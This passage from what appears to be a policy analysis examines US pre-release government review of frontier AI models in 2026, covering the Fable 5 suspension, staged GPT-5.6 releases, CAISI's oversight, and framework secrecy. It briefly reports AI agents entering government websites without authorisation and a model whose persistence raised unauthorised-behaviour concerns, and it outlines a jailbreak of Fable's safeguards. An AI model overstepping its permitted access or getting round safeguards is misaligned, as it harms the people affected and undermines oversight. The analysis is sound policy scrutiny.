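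The two sides disagree about what came before the letter. The administration says Anthropic did not take Amazon's finding seriously. Anthropic says the government gave it only verbal evidence of a jailbreak, and that Lutnick did not explain the security concern in any detail.

Most of the public evidence suggests that Amazon's finding was minor. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities. Every model the company tested could also write the same exploit code, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, but Alex Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity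 review* (2026) reports that he found no risk that other public models didn't also pose.

Officials may have been more worried about future jailbreaks than about this one. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* reported that Amazon's work convinced them that jailbreaks giving users Fable's full hacking ability would soon follow. That is a better reason to act than the vulnerabilities themselves, since someone had got past the safeguards within days of launch. But the government has not published the evidence for this prediction. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the department had acted on its own evaluation of the risks, and he said CAISI makes such assessments.

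Access to the models returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations and for its own foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time", as Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported from a copy of his letter. On 30 June, 18 days after the first letter, the government lifted the controls on both models, and Fable was available again the next day. Mythos 5 was still limited to a small group of American organisations on 9 July.

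By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI did agree, the old safeguards were a weak reason to take the model away from every user.

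Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to later models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. It will lend staff and computing power for testing and notify officials of significant jailbreaks. These promises may outlast the classifier because they affect every major release that follows.

### The legal basis for the suspension

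The executive order of 2 June gave Lutnick no power to do this. He used export control law instead, through an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which Kessler heads, uses these letters to tell a single company privately that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, calls it unprecedented to apply export controls to AI models and to providing access to them.

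Lutnick cited two provisions. One concerns military-intelligence uses in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, although his letter covered foreign nationals from all countries. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

Whether either provision applies depends on whether using a model counts as exporting it. If a company gives controlled technology to a foreign national in the United States, the law can treat this as an export to that person's country, but only if the company has "released" the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that Anthropic had not released it, because a user sends text and gets text back without seeing the model's weights or code. The bureau has classified cloud computing as a service outside its rules and written that potential access to a technology is not a release.

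The government's best reply is probably that a rival can copy a model through distillation, by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the answers. Anthropic itself has warned that Chinese companies do this. But the same essay points out that the rules on exports inside the United States don't cover software in the form that computers run, even though a skilled engineer can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. It is hard to see why laborious copying should count as a release for AI models but not for ordinary software.

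One company challenged Commerce's action in court on 23 June, a week before the controls ended. Members of Congress had already objected in a letter to Lutnick on 18 June, saying that his action appeared to be a significant new use of export law (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

The letter to Anthropic was quick to produce because it needed few signatures. Kessler told the House committee that it had not gone through an interagency review, and that such letters don't require the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications, to formally agree. According to S&P Global (2026), he added that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the process in the June order. That remark gives developers good reason to take even polite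 requests seriously.

### GPT-5.6 Sol, 24 June to 9 July

OpenAI was already talking to the administration about GPT-5.6 before Anthropic withdrew its models. OpenAI had a family of three models ready: Sol, the most capable, and the cheaper Terra and Luna. The Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy asked the company to start the release with a small group of partners.

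On 24 June, Altman told his staff about the request and said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" (Stan, 2026, *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release*). He also spoke to Lutnick that day. The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that Lutnick warned OpenAI not to go ahead without sign-off from more agencies, even though OpenAI had already shared its plan for a limited release with senior officials. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability.

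On 26 June, OpenAI opened the preview to about 20 customers, whom it didn't name. The restriction covered Terra and Luna as well as Sol. OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it did not want such a process to become the "long-term default", because the process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including those who defend computer networks. It had agreed because it thought this was the quickest way to a broad release.

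Accounts of how customers gained access differ slightly. OpenAI wrote only that it had shared their participation with the government, while the Associated Press said the administration had approved them. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) gives the most detail, reporting that, according to OpenAI, the company sent names and the government gave feedback. None of these accounts mentions a customer that officials rejected.

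Between 27 June and 7 July, CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical staff to Washington to answer questions. Outside experts kept attacking the safeguards. OpenAI had already used more than 700,000 GPU-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. CAISI's tests and results are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether it found anything OpenAI had missed.

Late on 7 July, OpenAI announced that all three models would launch that Thursday. A source told Axios that the administration had given the company a green light. A White House official disputed that description, saying that "no such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when and how widely to release their models.

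On 9 July, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public. Altman told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, but he did not specify any (Fortune, 2026). According to Quartz (2026), he described a "collaborative back and forth" in which reviewers raised concerns and OpenAI resolved them. He said Lutnick, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross took part.

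The government clearly caused OpenAI to limit the release to approved customers, since OpenAI said so at the time and complained about it. The government probably also caused most of the 13-day wait. But OpenAI also gave another reason for releasing the model in phases. Although Sol fell below OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking, the company acknowledged that benchmarks can't capture every way people might use the model or combine it with other tools. OpenAI might have started with a short preview anyway, perhaps with more customers.

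The "many changes" are harder to attribute. Some presumably addressed officials' concerns, but others may have come from the preview, which OpenAI was using to find out whether its filters blocked too much legitimate work. Until someone lists the changes, Altman's remark is evidence that the review affected the product, but not that it made the product much safer.

The White House official was right that no law required OpenAI to wait. But Lutnick had forced a competitor's models offline less than two weeks before he called Altman. He also publicly described the Fable negotiations as the government working with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model. That is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that companies need no approval.

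### GPT-6 Astra, August and September

Altman demonstrated Astra in Washington in late July. On 2 September, he appeared with Lutnick at a G20 meeting on innovation in North Carolina and said that the administration had reviewed the model. He called the review a "productive process", according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). NDTV Profit reported him as saying that taking part was voluntary, "but we of course did it".

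OpenAI began a staged release the next day, starting with selected customers. Officials had completed the voluntary framework by 3 August, 31 days earlier, so the government could have had Astra for the full 30 days the order allows. But no public record appears to show when testers received the model, which agencies tested it, or whether the NSA classed it as a covered frontier model.

OpenAI itself determined that Astra had reached its Critical level for hacking, the first of its models to do so. The company's rules then required stronger safeguards during development and before release, whether or not the government reviewed the model. The safeguards and at least part of the caution about the release therefore came from OpenAI. In July, Altman had mentioned changes that officials asked for, but he mentioned none this time. The review may still have led to changes, or it may have confirmed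 what OpenAI already planned.

OpenAI rated Astra more dangerous than Sol, but the government's visible intervention was much stronger for Sol. One likely reason is that in June officials had no agreed process and were still dealing with Fable. Another is that OpenAI had put strict measures in place for Astra by September, which left officials less to ask for. If so, a review with no visible effect may still have worked, because a developer that expects a review may fix problems before it starts.

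### GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI held back itself

On 28 September OpenAI said it was delaying the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to The Siasat Daily. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI attributed the delay to its own researchers' concerns, and there is no sign that a government body asked for it.

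OpenAI had some outside reasons to be cautious. It had just disclosed that its agents had entered government websites without authorisation, and AI executives were due to meet Trump the day after the announcement. But holding back a flagship model is expensive, and OpenAI could have found a cheaper way to look responsible if that was all it wanted.

The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, fifty days after that announcement. The public had waited nearly four times as long as it did for Sol. The June order's hacking test would have missed the reason for the delay, so the developer's willingness to act on its own tests mattered more to this release than anything officials could have measured under the order.

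### From feedback to refusal

The table lists the possible outcomes of a review, from the mildest to the most forceful.

| Outcome | Has it happened? | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|
| Private feedback | Yes. Officials raised concerns about Sol for OpenAI to resolve | None needed, because the developer takes part voluntarily |
| A fix | Yes. Anthropic trained a new classifier for Fable 5 | Usually voluntary, but Anthropic made this fix under export controls |
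| Early access for defenders | Yes. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations in April | The company's own decision; the June order has since set up a voluntary process |
| Staged access | Yes. OpenAI limited Sol to about 20 customers, and Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to listed organisations | A White House request for Sol; export control law for Mythos 5 |
| Delay | Yes. The public waited 13 days for Sol | The same White House request |
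| Forced withdrawal | Yes. Fable 5 was offline from 12 June to 1 July | Export control law, which a company challenged in court |
| Permanent refusal | No known case | No American law requires a licence to release an AI model |

These outcomes overlap. Staged access for 20 customers is a delay for everyone else, and a developer may make a fix to end a delay. The government can also use a stronger measure to get a weaker one, as it did when Anthropic rebuilt a filter while its models were offline.

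A request has no legal force, while an export control letter shut down a product that Anthropic said it had deployed to hundreds of millions of people. American officials had no established power to take the intermediate step of ordering a short pause on one risky feature, for stated reasons and with a right of appeal. Anthropic wrote on the day of the suspension that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in statute.

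### Does a staged release buy time?

The main argument for staged release is that defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before attackers get it. An administration official made a version of this argument when explaining the Fable suspension to Axios. The official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own defences, which might take a few weeks.

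How much a head start helps depends on how quickly defenders can repair flaws. Suppose defenders get a model 13 days before the public, and attackers need five days after public release to find and exploit a flaw. A software company that needs 15 days to find and repair that flaw finishes three days before attackers can exploit it. Without the head start, the company would have been exposed for 10 days. A hospital that needs 60 days would still be exposed for 42 days, down from 55.

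This works only if the right customers get the model early. A company that maintains a widely used browser or operating system could use it to protect millions of people at once, while a bank would mostly protect itself. OpenAI did not name Sol's first customers, so outsiders cannot judge how much protection those 13 days provided.

Attackers must also lack an equivalent model. The argument was fairly strong for Mythos Preview in April, when UK AISI found it well ahead of earlier models. It was weaker for Sol because GPT-5.5, which was already public, had come close to Mythos Preview on several tests. OpenAI reported that Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. If Anthropic's tests were right, the argument fails for the behaviour in Amazon's report, because attackers could already get the same help from several other models.

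The Fable suspension also took a defensive tool away from the people it was supposed to benefit. Trusted partners were using Mythos 5 to look for flaws in their own systems. They lost access for two weeks along with everyone else, and foreign partners waited longer. An attacker who already had a different model was unaffected, so the suspension may have made these organisations slightly less safe during those two weeks.

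### Cost, favouritism and unclear criteria

Developers lose sales during a delay, and their customers lose time. The loss was probably modest for Sol, since the delay lasted 13 days and some customers had access throughout. The Fable suspension was more disruptive because people were already using the model and had no warning. Anthropic argued that if a narrow jailbreak were enough to recall a model, the same standard would stop nearly all new releases, because every developer's safeguards have such gaps. This argument serves Anthropic's interests, but it is consistent with what government testers have found elsewhere.

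The fix, a stricter filter, continues to hinder ordinary programmers and security staff, some of whom had complained about Fable's safeguards before the suspension.

Favouritism is a risk whenever officials choose who gets a product first. A company with Sol in June could work faster than a competitor that had to wait until July. Critics told Fortune that without published criteria or an appeal process, the government could discriminate between companies and leave the losers with no legal recourse. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called the result "effectively a backdoor licensing regime". Dean Ball, who used to advise the Trump administration on AI, also described it as an informal licensing regime with no consistent rules.

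They objected to the process but offered no evidence of abuse, since none of them pointed to a customer that officials had unfairly favoured or excluded. But two facts gave grounds for suspicion. On the day of Sol's public release, Altman confirmed that OpenAI was still discussing a possible government stake in the company. A government that owned part of OpenAI would profit from its sales while reviewing its models and those of its competitors. Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon when Commerce suspended its models. Neither fact proves that officials treated the two companies differently for improper reasons, but published criteria would make that easier to check.

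Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, objected to the unpredictability. He wrote on LinkedIn that the episode illustrated the risks of "ad hoc, transactional policymaking". He also called the Biden administration's proposed AI rules flawed and too complex, but he thought companies could at least have predicted what those rules required.

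Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, have started drafting a common scale for how serious a jailbreak is. It has four criteria:

- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do;
- how many kinds of attack it works for;
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack;
- how easily other people could discover it.

If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's jailbreak would score low on the first criterion. It would also score low on the second, because it drew out only a narrow set of behaviours. It would probably score high on the third, because by Anthropic's account it consisted of little more than asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. Such a simple request is also easy to discover. Under the scale, officials and the company would have had to say which score justified a recall, which Commerce has never publicly explained. They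 could still have disagreed about how much weight to give each score, so the scale would not have settled the dispute.

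## Who controls the testers and who sees the results

The Commerce Department never publicly explained why one jailbreak justified withdrawing Fable 5 from its users, and CAISI could not explain it either. At about the same time, White House officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments. During 2026, CAISI lost two directors and became able to say much less in public, while the White House took a larger part in running it. Reporters learned most of this from unnamed officials, so the general account is more certain than the details.

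### Two directors and a halt in publication

Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, became CAISI's director in April 2026, and the White House removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* links his removal partly to the administration's antipathy toward Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal story, reports that some officials held the same view. No official appears to have given that reason on the record.

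Around the same time, Commerce Secretary Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to manage CAISI with him. The invitation became public only in October, when a senior Commerce official described it to The Information, according to a Reuters report carried by CNA. If the account is right, Cairncross was already helping to run CAISI when he intervened in its work that summer.

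In June, Cairncross and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new executive order, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. They also said the White House had made CAISI take down its May announcement about Google, Microsoft and xAI, which would explain the dead link that reporters found. A White House spokeswoman praised Cairncross's work and said the whole administration was working closely together. Some government officials resented him for taking more control, because they thought the order had set up a new group to do work CAISI was already doing.

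The halt was supposed to last while agencies implemented the order, but the Associated Press reported in November that CAISI had stopped publishing its research. There was at least one exception, the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with UK AISI in July. CAISI kept testing models internally throughout.

CAISI's next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director of CAISI. In a letter to Lutnick on 13 August, Khanna (2026) cited public reporting that the White House had "abruptly ousted" both Burns and Fall. The Associated Press says that Fall resigned. Both accounts may be partly right, since officials can push someone to resign, but the evidence of a forced exit is much stronger for Burns.

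### Questions from Congress

Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from China, asked Lutnick to justify the two departures, the deleted announcement and the halt in publication by 1 September. He also complained that CAISI had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2026). Those findings are odd ones to keep from the public, since they reveal nothing about American models or hacking methods. Lutnick does not seem to have replied publicly.

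On 30 June, before Khanna's request, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to Cairncross and Kratsios about the reported halt. He asked them to let CAISI publish as much of its research as possible (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He argued that good public research on models helps the American companies that build models and benchmarks.

Five Democratic senators wrote to six senior officials on 3 August about the restrictions on Fable 5, Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary, and for a public framework in law, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*.

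### The lawsuit over the August framework

The White House finished its voluntary testing framework around the time the senators wrote. Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would see it. The June order neither requires nor forbids publishing the framework.

The companies under review helped to shape the White House's framework for evaluating AI models, which the public could not read. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials went through the final version with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller ones. Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, reported that Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish it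 "baffling".

Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the group's case that the executive branch is choosing which products companies can release and who gets them, with no outside oversight. That claim goes further than the June order, which gives nobody the power to refuse a release, but it is closer to what happened in practice that month.

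A White House spokesperson answered that the administration was not going to "broadcast" things to everyone just because they were unclassified, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued*. Democrats were still pressing for the text on 6 October, according to Gold (2026) in *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*.

On 30 October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. It did have to supply an index of what it was withholding. The fullest summary comes from a small news site, in Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). The index covers 30 records with 60 pages in total:

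- The framework itself is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cites national security, a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, and legal privilege.
- A seven-page draft executive order from 24 May is the only record it offered on the framework's legal authority.
- The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, sent between 25 June and 17 September, that identify trusted partners cleared for early access to a covered model. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists.

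Officials sent the first of these messages the day before OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6 Sol, and five weeks before the framework was final. If the index describes the messages accurately, the government was clearing partners by name that summer. The White House said in July that companies needed no permission to release a model, but to a customer waiting for clearance, the process might have looked like a permission requirement.

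The government also claims that it can't separate out any part of the framework for release. That is hard to accept for all seven pages, since the June order publicly describes what the framework must contain. Among other grounds, the government cites a privilege for internal deliberation, which normally protects advice given before a decision, but the White House calls the framework complete. The national security claim may be stronger, at least for passages about the classified test. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of these claims.

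### CAISI moves closer to the White House

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, heads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*.

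Eight days later, it was reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told The Information that the move was needed because of coordination problems with Commerce. The official did not name the three.

By 8 November, two former government officials had described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, saying that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. They may have meant the same plan, but the difference matters because a formal transfer leaves a record that Congress can examine. If staff report informally, it may be impossible to establish later who told them to drop a finding. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about CAISI, and the AP's report appears to be the latest public account of whom CAISI reports to.

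### Money and staff

Congress gave CAISI $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The Associated Press puts this at about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget. Transformer puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, and says UK AISI has almost six times as much. Both comparisons imply a UK AISI budget of between $80 million and $90 million.

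Transformer also reports that UK AISI has more than three times CAISI's staff. CAISI's people are widely considered strong, and its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead alignment research at OpenAI. But the staff is small, and realistic tests are expensive. Two laboratory trials a year like the $1.9 million one on novices would use 38% of the annual appropriation.

The House science committee unanimously approved a bill in June that would write CAISI into law and authorise $20 million a year. Its sponsor, the Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs closer to $100 million. He proposed that amount but withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much CAISI would need. Transformer gives another reason for the withdrawal, which is that House rules capped the amount at $20 million. Kratsios told the committee in July that CAISI could "certainly benefit" from more resources,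 partly because the experts it needs can earn far more in industry. In November the Associated Press still reported CAISI's funding as $10 million, so it does not seem to have received new money.

Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish. The bill also calls for a study of whether to move CAISI out of NIST, which is part of the Commerce Department. That department exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with testing that delays a product. The bill's reported terms would not, however, require anyone to act on CAISI's findings.

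### The arguments about secrecy

The White House says that parts of the evaluation legitimately need to stay secret. The usual reasons are sound, within limits. Leaked test tasks lose their value, details of unpatched flaws help attackers, and developers would share less if rivals could read about their models before launch. The last reason mostly stops applying on release day, when rivals can buy access to the model and test it themselves.

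None of these reasons for secrecy justifies withholding the fact that a review took place, how long it lasted or what kinds of risk it examined. On 9 September, 28 groups, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the left-leaning Center for American Progress, asked Trump to publish the framework. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) concedes that the government may have to withhold parts of it, but not the standards, requirements, structure or operational details.

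The groups also argue that a framework shared only with the largest companies puts smaller and open-source developers at a disadvantage. Some smaller companies attended the August meeting, which weakens the argument a little, but a start-up that wasn't invited still has to guess what officials will want from it.

The five senators object that customers who can't predict when Washington will restrict an American model may turn to Chinese ones. That is a forecast, but the Fable suspension gave foreign customers a reason to consider Chinese models.

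Secrecy also lets developers cite a review that nobody else can read. Altman did this for GPT-6 Astra, as did Anthropic for Fable 5's safeguards. Both may have described the reviews accurately. But while CAISI isn't publishing its reviews, it can't add the caveats that a developer leaves out, and readers can't tell how thorough the testing was.

CAISI's reputation suffers too. Transformer notes that the developers' reports on GPT-5.6 and on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none that CAISI found, and suggests that UK AISI has been better at the work. That may be true, since UK AISI has a larger staff, but it's also possible that CAISI found just as much and nobody could say so in public. Members of Congress who are deciding whether to double CAISI's budget can't easily tell which explanation is right.

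### The arguments about White House control

The best argument for moving CAISI closer to the White House is that its work has had little influence where it is. Transformer reports that Fall received a briefing on what Anthropic's models could do, and that his office seems to have tested the model days before the June suspension. The outcome depended more on a struggle among people with influence over the president, including Wiles, Treasury Secretary Bessent and David Sacks, the former AI adviser. If the testers reported to Kratsios and Cairncross, their results would at least reach people who take part in such decisions. Some people also told the Associated Press that being closer to Trump could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money.

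Critics fear that officials will alter or mute findings in deference to the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to do the testing. There is no public evidence that anyone has changed a CAISI finding. But with publication halted, outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change. Staff may also feel pressure, having seen one director lose his job within days. The pressure could also work the other way, since an administration feuding with a company might welcome an alarming report about its model.

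Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice objects on different grounds that putting intelligence and defence officials in charge frames model safety as a national security matter that needs discretion and secrecy, which draws attention away from risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The record so far supports him on secrecy. His point about neglected risks is fair, but it applies almost as well to the old arrangement, because CAISI's evaluations already focused on national security.

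OpenAI has backed CAISI throughout. It discussed with administration officials the importance of preserving CAISI's power, and in early June it published a policy blueprint that called for more resources and responsibilities for the unit. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, told reporters that CAISI was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI has an interest in supporting CAISI because it is a familiar civilian partner that can't block a release, while security officials might judge a model too risky and delay it. OpenAI's reported requests concern CAISI's money and powers, not the publication of results. Sacks warned that overzealous testing could slow deployment, no matter who ran the tests.

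Logan Koepke of the civil rights group Upturn asks what government testers are for if companies also hire their own evaluators. One answer is that refusing a government tester such as CAISI is more awkward than refusing a private evaluator, though a company can limit either one's access or stop working with it.

### UK AISI publishes from inside a ministry

On paper, UK AISI is no more independent of politicians than CAISI. It belongs to a government department, and its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Its interim director, appointed in September 2025, was previously chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, and the institute works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre. UK AISI still publishes some of its work, so being close to political leaders and intelligence agencies does not make publication impossible.

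UK AISI answers to ministers, yet it publishes success rates, computing budgets, the faults in its own tests and even a report on its agents' attacks on real people. The White House could therefore direct CAISI's work more closely and still let it publish. British ministers may find this openness easier than the White House would, because most of the models UK AISI tests come from American companies, so a bad result rarely embarrasses a British one.

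UK AISI's openness has limits. It withheld its biology findings on o1, and it published its results for GPT-6.2 Astra too late to inform anyone's decision about the release. No public rules appear to govern what a developer may ask it to withhold, and it has some reason to avoid offending developers because it depends on them for access. Readers therefore can't tell whether an omission protects the public or a company.

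### What could be published without helping attackers

Most of what an outsider needs in order to judge a review is of little use to an attacker.

| Part of the result | When to publish it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, length of access, fields tested, safeguards on or off | On release | Shows how far the review reached and reveals no method of attack |
| Attempts, computing budget, success rate, scores of earlier models | On release | UK AISI already publishes much of this for hacking |
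| Known faults in the test | On release | Readers need them to interpret the scores |
| Number and severity of safeguard flaws, and how many the developer fixed | After the fixes | Shows whether the review changed the product |
| Working jailbreaks and unpatched software flaws | After repair, if at all | Attackers could use them directly |
| Test tasks and answers | Not while the test is in use | Developers could train on them, and some contain dangerous knowledge |
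| Criteria for choosing trusted partners | At once | Criteria don't reveal anyone's customer list |
| Partners' names | With the partners' consent | Thieves may target organisations that hold a powerful model |

Criminals could use published hacking scores to choose a model. Publishing a high score adds little risk when the developer already advertises the model's hacking skill, and defenders can use the score to prepare. Biology results need more caution, because a report that a model helps most with one step in making a pathogen would point readers to that step. Testers should therefore publish a broad result for the whole field and keep the breakdown secret.

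The senators' request for an unclassified answer with a classified annex is a workable model for handling information that has to stay secret. Members of Congress and cleared staff could read the annex and check that the public summary matched it, though they would need technical help to do that well.

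## What voluntary access leaves out, and the binding alternatives

Clearer rules on publication would help only with reviews that take place. In the United States and Britain, a review before release needs the developer's consent. The European Union can fine a developer that refuses to let officials evaluate a model. Members of Congress have proposed compulsory reviews, but no US federal law required one as of early December 2026.

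### What the developer controls

When access is voluntary, the developer decides whether to take part, which version of a model to hand over and when, how long testers can use it, and what to do about the findings.

Under voluntary access, a developer can make a review nearly worthless without breaking any promise, by giving the government a weaker early checkpoint or waiting until just before launch to provide access. It could still truthfully say that the government had tested the model.

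According to Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, US officials reportedly told companies to submit models under the unpublished August framework as close to launch-ready as possible. Testing models at that stage makes the results more relevant to what the public will use, but leaves less time to fix any problems they reveal.

The framework reportedly covers closed models, whose developers don't release the weights, if they are state of the art and pose a national security risk. A person familiar with the briefing told Nolan that officials had not clearly defined either condition. A developer could therefore argue that its model doesn't qualify. OpenAI made a similar argument in 2025, when it published no safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach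 of trust’*).

One reported term would reduce the developer's control. Models under review would stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who used them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Nolan takes "employees" to mean the developer's own staff. If so, a review could interrupt internal use for up to 30 days. But the word might instead refer to government employees.

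### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without publishing any information about safety tests. According to a timeline by the activist group PauseAI, Google's head of product for Gemini explained on 3 April that the model was an "experimental" release. By then Google had offered it to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions.

Google had given UK AISI earlier generations of Gemini to evaluate, but in April it would not tell Fortune (2025) whether it had done the same with this one. It published a short model card 22 days after release and a 17-page version with details of specific evaluations on 28 April, 34 days after release. The longer version mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

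In an open letter on 29 August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which it had signed at the Seoul summit in 2024. Google replied that its models undergo safety checks "including by UK AISI" as part of development, and that Gemini 2.5 was no exception. But it told TIME that UK AISI had received the model only after the public release.

The complaint about disclosure is strong. Signatories had promised to report publicly on capabilities and risks, and to explain whether and how outsiders such as government institutes took part in testing. Google took five months to confirm UK AISI's role. Calling the model experimental is a poor excuse when anyone could use it. The complaint about access is weaker, because the pledge as TIME describes it did not require a government test before release, so Google could have kept it by disclosing that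 no such test took place.

The letter asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name the testers and the dates of their tests. These changes would let outsiders see when a government test came too late, but would not give UK AISI the model earlier.

Other companies have also been late with safety information. By the end of that August, xAI had not published a safety report for Grok 4, which it released in July. OpenAI published its report on Deep Research 22 days after launch. Neither case shows whether governments had early access, since a company can brief officials without publishing anything.

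Peter Kyle, later Britain's technology secretary, said during the 2024 election campaign that he would "require" leading companies to share their safety tests. By February 2025 the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI, partly to stay closer to the Trump administration's approach.

### Developers with no known agreement

Meta was the only major US developer without a testing agreement in June 2026, when the administration emailed to press it to submit its models. Reuters' *US presses Meta to agree to AI reviews as security concerns rise* cited the New York Times for this and added Meta's reply that it hoped to sign soon. There appears to be no later report that it did. In May, Tom's Hardware had overlooked Meta when it wrote that every major US lab was taking part.

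Meta may still give the government access through the White House framework. It attended the August meeting about the framework, and the companies there agreed to the arrangement, according to Nolan. But the June order covers only hacking, so this access wouldn't replace CAISI's work on biological and chemical risks.

NIST has announced agreements with five companies. They do not include Nvidia, which also develops models, or any Chinese or European developer.

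### Why companies agree, and why some might not

Government testers can offer a company expertise it can't easily hire, such as the nuclear weapons knowledge behind Anthropic's classifier. They also find security flaws for free. A favourable review helps a company's reputation, and customers may come to prefer models that the government has reviewed, which worries some makers of open-weight models, according to Nolan.

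Federal agencies buy AI models, so a company that wants their business has a reason to cooperate. Cooperation also helps companies avoid regulation, because a voluntary system that seems to work weakens the case for a compulsory one. When the White House announced its accord with AI companies in September, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with them instead of regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*). A prominent refusal to cooperate would make that position harder to defend.

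Developers also have good reasons to decline. In an analysis of the June order, the law firm Ropes & Gray advises developers to examine how the government will protect their intellectual property before they opt in. It adds that a foreign company might face objections at home if it gave its model to an American signals intelligence agency.

The incentives are probably weakest in some of the cases where a test would be most useful. A developer losing customers to a rival has the most to gain from launching at once. One that suspects its model will do badly has a reason to avoid a government test. If that developer also sells little to the government, it has less to lose by declining.

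### Is the June order compulsory in practice?

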